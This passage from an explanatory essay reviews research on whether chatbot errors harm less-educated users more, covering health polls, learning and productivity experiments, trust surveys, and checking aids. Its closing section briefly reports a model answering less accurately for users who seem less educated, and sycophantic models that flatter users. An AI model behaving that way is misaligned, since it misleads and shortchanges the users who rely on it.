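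KFF (2026) found a smaller difference in its poll of February and March. Among users with household incomes below $40,000, 32% said the cost of seeing a provider was a major reason they used AI for health, compared with 19% of all users. Of the people who had used AI for advice on physical health, 58% later followed up with a doctor. KFF compared follow-up by age but not by education.

Income is only a rough guide to education, since a self-employed plumber may earn more than a lecturer on short contracts. Less-educated people earn less on average, so they probably have more trouble paying for a second opinion, but these polls don't show how much more. The difference should be smaller in countries where seeing a doctor is free. Neither poll covers law or welfare benefits, where the person who could correct a mistake might be a union representative or an adviser at a charity.

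If errors harm less-educated users more because their incomes are lower, the harm is just as real, but the 1970 reasoning about how people learn doesn't explain it. A highly educated person with no savings would face the same problem.

### Learning from AI

In two online experiments in 2024, Americans read about little-known historical events. In the first, 193 people read about the Seattle general strike of 1919, either in a ChatGPT summary or in a blog post adapted from one by experts at the University of Washington. In the second, about 1,900 people, a sample that resembled the American population, read about the strike and about student protests that began in 1968, either in AI summaries or in shortened Wikipedia articles. In both experiments, people who read the AI summaries answered more factual questions correctly, by about half a standard deviation. In the second, people gained at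 every level of education.

The researchers made sure the texts contained the facts they tested. For the first experiment, they gave ChatGPT the questions and answers and told it to include them, which may have made those facts easier to spot than in the blog post. For the second, they made the comparison fairer by choosing questions that readers could answer from any of the texts, and the advantage of the AI summaries was just as large. The AI sentences also tended to be shorter and easier to read.

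So the experiments measured how much participants remembered and didn't require them to notice mistakes. Readers would presumably learn a false date from a clear summary as easily as a true one. In the second experiment, some participants read summaries that the researchers had deliberately slanted to the left or right, and they too remembered more than the Wikipedia readers.

If everyone gains equally, less-educated people end up better informed but just as far behind. That is better than the widening gap the knowledge gap hypothesis predicts. Equal gains may depend on receiving a finished summary, since less-educated people also seemed to do better with finished news articles than when they had to search for themselves.

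In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) report experiments with 2,858 people in the UK, who researched subjects such as immigration and climate change. Participants rated their agreement with true and false statements before and after their research. Using a chatbot increased belief in true statements and reduced belief in false ones, as did ordinary internet search, and the chatbot users took about two minutes less. Results were similar even when the researchers told the chatbot to support whatever the user already believed.

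The title of Luettgau and colleagues' paper is a little stronger than its evidence. They decided in advance to treat differences between −0.05 and 0.05 on their scale as negligible. By the usual rule, they could claim equivalence only if the whole range of plausible differences fell within those limits, but it ran from −0.09 to 0.13. A difference of 0.13, which remains possible, would be half the effect of doing any research at all (0.26). Their main analyses also did not compare people by education.

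Language models may be less useful than web search for learning how to do something, according to research that Price (2025) summarises in *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search*.

What people say they learned is weaker evidence. In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), people who tried a voting-advice chatbot typically gave a 5 out of 7 when asked how much they agreed that they understood the political landscape better. Those who already liked AI or used chatbots often reported learning more. People can feel better informed without learning much, as Yang and colleagues found with social media.

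### Doing a task with AI

The most direct evidence on education comes from Argentina. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) gave 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a café, a food delivery service or an appliance shop. Participants had to read a short report and reply with a diagnosis and a solution. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant that already had the report. The less-educated group had finished high school but had completed less than half of any further course, while the better-educated group had completed more than half of one.

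Afterwards, everyone answered questions about the same problem without using AI. The table shows average scores in standard deviations, with the less-educated group that had no AI set at zero.

| Task and group | No AI during the task | AI during the task |
|---|---|---|
| Reply to the boss, less schooling | 0 | 1.24 |
| Reply to the boss, more schooling | 0.55 | 1.38 |
| Gap | 0.55 | 0.14 |
| Questions afterwards, less schooling | 0 | 0.17 |
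| Questions afterwards, more schooling | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Gap | 0.30 | 0.20 |

With AI, less-educated people wrote much better replies than better-educated people did without it, and the gap between the two groups shrank by about three quarters. Most of that gain depended on having the assistant. In the questions afterwards, the less-educated group kept a small benefit from having used AI, but the gap narrowed by an amount that chance could easily produce.

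Cruces and colleagues did not plant errors in the assistant's answers, so the experiment can't show who would have caught them, but how people used the answers gives a hint. Among those who used the assistant, 64% pasted AI text into their reply in full, and less-educated people were 10 percentage points more likely to do so. Better-educated people more often paraphrased the text or combined it with their own writing. Someone who pastes a draft unchanged may have read it carefully first, but if they didn't, any mistakes in it reach the boss.

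People who got a lot of help from the assistant wrote good replies however long they worked, but those who spent longer did better on the questions afterwards. They scored 0.73 standard deviations above people who had used little help and little time, while those who had rushed scored only 0.07 above that same group. Participants chose how long to spend, so the slower ones may have been more conscientious.

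The experiment included nobody without a high school diploma, and participants needed a personal computer. The result also depends on using a task that better-educated people do better when they work without AI. Cruces and colleagues report that performance without AI did not differ by education in Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia's *No great equalizer* (2023), an experiment with a representative British sample, so AI had no such gap to close.

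Other research compares people by skill and often finds the same narrowing. In one experiment, students wrote one essay with AI and one without, and AI improved the weaker writers' essays more. Cruces and colleagues also describe a study of 5,172 customer-support agents, in which an AI assistant helped novices and less-skilled agents resolve 30% to 34% more problems an hour but made little difference to the most experienced.

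*Equalizer or amplifier?* (Bigoni, Ichino and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that computers increased inequality between people with different levels of education but reduced it between people with different levels of cognitive ability. A study in which AI helps weaker performers therefore doesn't show that it helps less-educated people.

### When users have to choose what to follow

The same caution applies to a study in which weaker performers did worse. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues followed 640 people who ran small businesses in Kenya, such as farms, restaurants and clothing shops. A random half could ask an AI assistant for advice over WhatsApp, and the rest received business-training guides from the International Labour Organization.

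The assistant had no clear effect on average. But according to Columbia Business School's *AI widening gap between high and low performers*, businesses that had been doing poorly did nearly 10% worse because of it, while those that had been doing well did over 15% better. The loss among low performers is more certain than the gain among high performers, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

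Low and high performers asked similar questions and got similar advice, but acted on different parts of it. Low performers were more likely to follow generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or spending more on advertising, which can cost money without fixing the problem. High performers tended to choose suggestions that suited their business.

An invented example shows how this can produce an average effect of zero. Suppose half of an assistant's suggestions would each raise profits by 4% and the other half would each lower them by 4%. An owner who follows three good suggestions and one bad one gains about 8%, while an owner who follows one good one and three bad ones loses about 8%. Both owners received advice of the same quality, and an owner who chose at random would gain nothing on average.

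The suggestions can be bad without being false. Cutting prices works for some shops, so a fact-checker couldn't mark that advice as an error. The owner has to judge whether it suits their own shop, and knowing the business probably helps more with that than years of schooling do.

Otis and colleagues divided the owners by their earlier profits and revenue, and 90% of the whole sample had at least started college, so the low performers in this study were not less-educated people. The comparison group had training guides, so the study shows that low performers did worse with the assistant than with the guides, not that they did worse than they would have with no help.

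Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, found a similar split among 179 students at an American university. The students spent at least three hours a day for three days teaching themselves how language models work, using either ChatGPT or any resources except language models. ChatGPT raised test scores on average. The gains depended on how students rated their own ability to write prompts and to filter and check the answers, not on their grades or prior knowledge. Students who rated themselves low gained little or even did worse. Students who were good at using language models may also have found the material easier, since it was about language models, but the lack of any link with prior knowledge counts against this.

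*When GenAI increases inequality* (Roldán, 2024) reports that high-ability students also gained more than lower-ability students from using AI to prepare for a debating competition. Debaters can bring prepared arguments but have to answer their opponents without help.

These results seem to differ from the earlier ones because they depend more on what the user does. An essay or an email can be good because the AI wrote it well, and the history summaries contained the right facts by design. A business owner has to choose among suggestions of mixed quality, and a student has to learn something well enough to pass a test alone. Cruces and colleagues saw both patterns in one experiment, where the gap was much narrower while people had the assistant but little or no narrower once it was gone. However, the studies also differ in country, AI model and length, and none of them varied only the quality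 of the advice.

If this explanation is right, AI should help less-educated people most with tasks where its answers are reliable and ready to use, and least where some answers are wrong and they lack the knowledge to tell which.

### What people would use instead

A chatbot's errors do more harm only if the user would otherwise have been better informed. KFF found again in May 2026 that people with less schooling are more likely to get health information from social media. Of everyone who used social media this way, only 36% checked with a doctor every time or most of the time, and 21% checked a health agency's website that often. A chatbot that is wrong 6% of the time might still be an improvement over social media.

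People may also use chatbots in place of sources that are hard to get. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that politics made up a larger share of chatbot conversations in places with more restricted media and internet access, though such places differ in many other ways that could explain this.

The next table uses the same school-leaver, who catches 30% of errors, and graduate, who catches 50%. It scores each right answer as +1 and each uncaught error as −5, and assumes that both users accept every right answer. The figures for their usual sources are also invented. Questions not counted in those figures either got no answer or got a wrong one that the person caught.

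| Per 100 questions | School-leaver | Graduate |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers from the chatbot | 94 | 95 |
| Uncaught errors from the chatbot | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| Net value of the chatbot | 73 | 82.5 |
| Right answers from the usual source | 60 | 90 |
| Uncaught errors from the usual source | 10 | 2 |
| Net value of the usual source | 10 | 80 |
| Gain from using the chatbot instead | 63 | 2.5 |

The chatbot's errors do the school-leaver more harm, but they also gain far more from the chatbot. This can remain true even if each error does more harm. If the harm from each uncaught error were 10 instead of 5, the school-leaver's gain would rise from 63 to 92, because more errors go uncaught with the usual source than with the chatbot.

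The result reverses if the chatbot replaces something better. Suppose the school-leaver would otherwise have asked a nurse who gives 97 right answers and 1 uncaught error per 100 questions, for a net value of 92. Switching to the chatbot would then lower the net value by 19. The 14% of recent health users who skipped a visit to a provider may be in this position, though some will have avoided a visit they didn't need.

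Distrust can also do harm. In the medical experiment by Bean and colleagues, people often left a model's correct suggestion out of their final answer. If the school-leaver became more suspicious and caught 50% of errors instead of 30%, but also rejected a fifth of the right answers, the chatbot's net value would fall from 73 to about 60. They would avoid 1.2 errors and lose almost 19 right answers. The extra suspicion would be worthwhile only if an uncaught error did at least about 16 times as much harm as a right answer did good, which is plausible for a medicine dose but not for a library's opening hours. Someone who looked up the answers they doubted, instead of rejecting them, would lose only the time it took.

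## Do warnings and checking tools reach the people who need them?

People rarely check a chatbot's answer unless something makes them doubt it, and those who know that chatbots make mistakes have more reason to doubt. The knowledge gap hypothesis makes only one direct prediction about AI errors, and it concerns who learns that chatbots make mistakes. Because this fact is science news, better-educated people should learn it faster than everyone else as the media cover it more.

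### Who knows that chatbots make mistakes?

In surveys reported by Gottfried and colleagues, 96% of American adults had heard or read at least a little about AI in February 2026, and 48% had heard or read a lot, up from 26% in 2022. There can therefore be little gap in basic awareness, but people still differ in how much they have heard. Pew Research Center (2026) reports that 59% of upper-income adults had heard a lot about chatbots, compared with 36% of lower-income adults. One in five lower-income adults had heard nothing about them.

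Those figures compare incomes, not schooling. The press release *Rich more likely to use AI study finds* describes an analysis of both income and education among 10,087 Americans in Pew's American Trends Panel. People with more education or income were more likely to recognise AI in everyday products, feel familiar with it and use it. The Phoenix Center points out that the data date from 2022 and that the analysis treated ranked answers, such as "less often" and "almost constantly", as ordinary numbers. That makes the size of the differences less certain. Someone who knows that a streaming service uses AI to suggest films may also still not know that a chatbot can invent a court case.

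*How do people think AI works? (2026)* reports results closer to the prediction. It reanalyses an August 2025 survey of 2,301 American adults, of whom 51% knew what it means for an AI to "hallucinate". Another 21% thought it meant the AI was creating images in its mind, and 18% thought it meant too many questions had overwhelmed the AI. College-educated people were right more often. Only 28% of the whole sample knew that a chatbot answers by predicting which words should come next, while 45% thought it looked up the exact answer in a database.

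But a person can know that chatbots make mistakes without knowing the term "hallucinating." In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025. About 40% said they knew what people mean when they say AI is hallucinating, yet 74% agreed that an AI's answer might be wrong even when it sounds definitive. People with more schooling tend to know more vocabulary, so asking about the term probably exaggerates the education gap in knowing that chatbots make mistakes. Eom and colleagues report these answers only for the whole sample.

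There is reasonable evidence that better-educated people know more about AI, but not that publicity is widening the gap. Li, Xu and colleagues tested this in *Bridging the Knowledge Gap in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) with a national survey of 965 American adults. People with more education knew more about AI, and so did people who saw more about it on social media. But the knowledge gap between people of higher and lower status was about the same however much they saw there. This result comes from one survey and covers only social media, but it resembles what Hwang and Jeong found across many topics in 2009.

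### Do people who know less trust AI more?

The people most at risk would be those who know little about AI and believe what it tells them. In *The artificial intelligence divide*, Wang, Boerman and colleagues (2025) looked for such groups among 1,088 people surveyed in the Netherlands in June 2021. They tested knowledge with four true-or-false statements and asked people to rate their own skills and their attitude to AI. They then used a statistical method to sort people with similar answers into five groups.

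Two of the groups had almost no skills. The "unskilled sceptics" (9% of the sample) strongly disliked AI, and the "neutral unskilled" (7%) had no strong feelings about it. Both were older and less educated than average. According to the published counts, 35% of people with secondary schooling or less were in one of these two groups, compared with 10% of people with a bachelor's degree or more. No group had both poor skills and enthusiasm for AI.

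That is mildly reassuring, but the survey covered software that recommends news and entertainment, and it predates ChatGPT by over a year. "Attitude" meant whether people liked having content tailored to them. Someone who dislikes tailored content may still believe a chatbot's answer about a tax form.

Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 1,397 American adults directly about trust in information from AI.

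| Answer | Four-year degree | No four-year degree |
|---|---|---|
| Feels they know a great deal or a good amount about AI | 55% | 39% |
| Feels they know hardly anything about AI | 9% | 25% |
| Can trust AI most or almost all of the time | 22% | 19% |
| Can trust AI only some of the time | 58% | 44% |
| Can hardly ever trust AI | 19% | 32% |

People without a degree were much more likely to distrust nearly everything AI produces, but about as likely as graduates to trust most of it. People who felt they knew hardly anything about AI trusted it least, with 44% saying they could hardly ever trust it, compared with 25% of those who felt they knew a great deal. A Rutgers survey of nearly 4,800 Americans also found more trust in AI among people with graduate degrees (60%) than overall (47%), though it asked whether AI would act in the public interest.

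These polls include many people who never use a chatbot, some of whom stay away because they have heard the warnings. Most non-users in Pew Research Center's survey gave possible inaccuracy as one of their reasons for not using one. But many people who do use chatbots know little about how they work or go wrong. In the August 2025 survey, 49% of users knew what hallucination meant, compared with 52% of non-users, and 44% of regular users thought the chatbot was looking answers up in a database.

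Knowing that AI makes errors doesn't ensure that people check its output, either. Times Higher Education's *Most students report AI errors but only half often check content* describes a British survey in which 85% of students who used AI had found problems in its output, but fewer than half said they regularly checked it. A general warning also doesn't identify which answers are wrong, so another one might mainly lead less-educated people, who already distrust AI more, to reject good answers.

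### Explanations, sources and contradictions

A chatbot can give people more information for judging its answer by explaining it or linking to sources. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* reports an experiment in which 308 American adults each answered eight questions with two possible answers. They had help from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right half the time. Theta gave its answer alone, with an explanation, with links to three sources, or with both. The table shows how often people's final answers agreed with Theta's.

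| What Theta provided | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67% | 78% |
| Answer and explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Answer and sources | 73% | 68% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

(People agreed with bare wrong answers more than with bare right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.)

Explanations made people more likely to accept an answer whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. But explanations can still help if the AI is usually right. If Theta were wrong on 6 questions in 100 and people behaved as they did in the experiment, they would get about 75 questions right with explanations and about 64 with the answer alone, even though they would catch fewer of the errors with explanations.

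Sources help most if people open them, but 189 of the 308 participants never did, while 45 opened at least one every time. When Theta was wrong but gave sources, people who opened them answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who did not. When it was wrong and gave no sources, people answered correctly 19.5% of the time.

The main analyses did not compare people by schooling, but these figures show how links could widen a gap. In a hypothetical case, graduates and less-educated users start out equally accurate, but graduates open sources half the time and less-educated users a fifth of the time. If opening a source is what improves people's answers, graduates would be right about 31% of the time when the AI is wrong, and less-educated users about 27%. Both groups would do better than without sources, but graduates would be 4 points ahead.

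Some of Theta's wrong answers contradicted their own explanations. Its answer to whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil was yes, but its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 70% of wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones. Only three of the twelve questions produced such contradictions, and those three may have been easier in other ways. Spotting the contradictions takes careful reading and a little arithmetic, which may well be easier for people with more schooling. The researchers suggest that software could find and highlight contradictions, which would save users some of that work, but they did not test this.

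### Admitting uncertainty

A chatbot can also say when it is unsure, or highlight the doubtful parts of an answer. According to the review of earlier research in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, some ways of doing this help people rely on AI appropriately and others do not.

A chatbot's expressions of doubt are more useful when they are concentrated on its wrong answers. Suppose 6 of its 100 answers are wrong, and it expresses doubt about 10, including 4 of the wrong ones. A user who looks up only those 10 can catch 4 errors. If the chatbot expressed doubt about 10 answers at random, checking them would catch fewer than one error on average. If it expressed doubt about every answer, that would be no more useful than a general warning.

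Accurately flagging doubtful answers could be especially useful to people who know little about a subject, because they wouldn't have to work out for themselves which answers to doubt. They would still have to look those answers up successfully, and Aslett and colleagues found that searching can backfire.

### Making people think first

Before chatbots became common, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (*To Trust or to Think*, 2021) tried to reduce overreliance on AI with "cognitive forcing", which means designing a tool to make people think before they accept its advice. One version made people wait for the AI's suggestion, which gave them time to form their own view.

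In one experiment, 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then the best replacement for it. A simulated AI gave a suggestion with an explanation and was right 75% of the time. When it was wrong, people who simply saw its suggestion picked the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 27% for people whom the tool forced to think. People with no AI picked correctly 49% of the time on the same questions, so forced thinking recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. Over all the questions, including those the AI got right, forced thinking made no significant difference.

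Buçinca and colleagues worried that the benefit would go mostly to people who were already better off, an outcome they call intervention-generated inequality. So they split participants by need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. These are the results for questions the AI got wrong.

| Result | High need for cognition, suggestion only | High need for cognition, forced thinking | Low need for cognition, suggestion only | Low need for cognition, forced thinking |
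|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| Picked the right ingredient | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Picked the right ingredient and replacement | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |

The researchers concluded that forced thinking mostly helped people who enjoy thinking, but the evidence is mixed. Both groups became much better at picking the right ingredient, by 21 and 17 points. Only the group that enjoys thinking more improved significantly at the whole task, gaining 9 points against the other group's 3. A rough calculation from the published margins of error suggests that chance could plausibly explain that difference.

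The people who enjoyed thinking also liked and trusted the tool less when it forced them to think, while the others did not seem to mind. Buçinca and colleagues therefore suggested that stricter prompts might suit people who get less enjoyment from thinking. But *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans (2026)* warns that too much disruption can overload people and make them do worse.

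Need for cognition is not the same as education, and this experiment included too few less-educated people to show what forced thinking does for them. Of the 191 participants who gave their education, 13 had stopped at high school and one had less schooling than that.

### Can people learn to spot errors?

Training could in principle help people use any chatbot, whatever its design. Jeong, Cho and Hwang (2012), in *Media Literacy Interventions*, combined 51 tests of programmes that taught people to judge the media critically. The average effect was 0.37 standard deviations, which would put a typical trained person ahead of about 64% of untrained people. Programmes worked better when they had more sessions and less well when they covered more components. Results were similar across age groups, settings and countries, but Jeong and colleagues don't list education among the characteristics they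 compared.

These programmes came before chatbots, and the average combines outcomes ranging from knowledge of the media to attitudes and behaviour. Someone who becomes more critical of the media may only have become more doubtful. Voluntary courses also have to attract the people who need them. The campaign to teach Cincinnati about the United Nations reached mostly the better educated, and an evening class on AI errors could easily do the same. School lessons would reach nearly all children, but not adults who have already left.

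Perhaps people could learn by practising with a chatbot that corrects them. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, a four-week study of 67 people at the MIT Media Lab. In each of three sessions, participants judged whether four headlines with pictures were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot, judged them again, and then judged new items alone. The researchers had removed items the chatbot got wrong, which made its corrections more reliable.

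With the chatbot's help, participants' accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points, but they did not get better at judging news on their own. They were 6.8 points less accurate at the start of the last session than at the start of the first, a difference that chance could explain. On new items judged after talking to the chatbot, they were 15.3 points less accurate in the last session than in the first, and nearly all of that decline came from failing to spot fakes.

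The decline is weak evidence that the chatbot damaged participants' skills, because nobody did the sessions without one. Boredom or tiredness could have caused the decline instead, as Rani and colleagues partly acknowledge. The finding that participants did not improve is more convincing, though 67 people are too few to rule out a small gain.

The chatbot's teaching style may matter. Participants whose chatbot asked guiding questions tended to be better at spotting fakes unaided at the start of sessions (a correlation of 0.46), while those whose chatbot gave the answer immediately tended to be worse (−0.31). MIT Media Lab's *Does using AI help us learn or just get quick answers?* recommends chatbots that guide people through the reasoning. However, the researchers did not assign these styles at random, and a chatbot may ask more questions of someone who is already reasoning well. Answering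 questions also takes more effort than reading an answer, so people who dislike effort might stop using a chatbot that teaches this way.

### Fixing the chatbot instead

Developers can also make chatbots more accurate, which protects people whether or not they check the answers. The table uses the earlier example of the school-leaver, who receives 6 wrong answers per 100 questions and catches 30% of them, and the graduate, who receives 5 and catches half. These figures and the changes to them in the table are invented.

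| Uncaught errors per 100 questions | School-leaver | Graduate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 4.2 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Training raises the shares caught to 35% and 70% | 3.9 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| The chatbot makes half as many errors | 2.1 | 1.25 | 0.85 |
| The chatbot makes half as many errors, and users stop catching any | 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

In this example, training helps both users but widens the gap, because it helps the graduate more. Halving the chatbot's errors halves the gap. The last row covers the possibility that, as chatbots improve, both users become careless and stop catching errors altogether. The school-leaver would still be better off than before, because they caught so few errors to begin with, but the graduate would be no better off.

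This assumes the improvement reaches everyone equally. It might not if developers keep their most accurate models for paying customers, or if a model answers less accurately when a user seems less educated, as Claude 3 Opus did in some tests by Poole-Dayan and colleagues.

The case for fixing the chatbot is strongest for sycophancy. Links and prompts mainly help users who are willing to question an answer, and most of the students Bo and colleagues tested did not notice the sycophancy. A less sycophantic model would correct a user's mistake even if the user suspected nothing. But people are more willing to return to a chatbot that flatters them, which gives developers a commercial reason to leave some of the flattery in.
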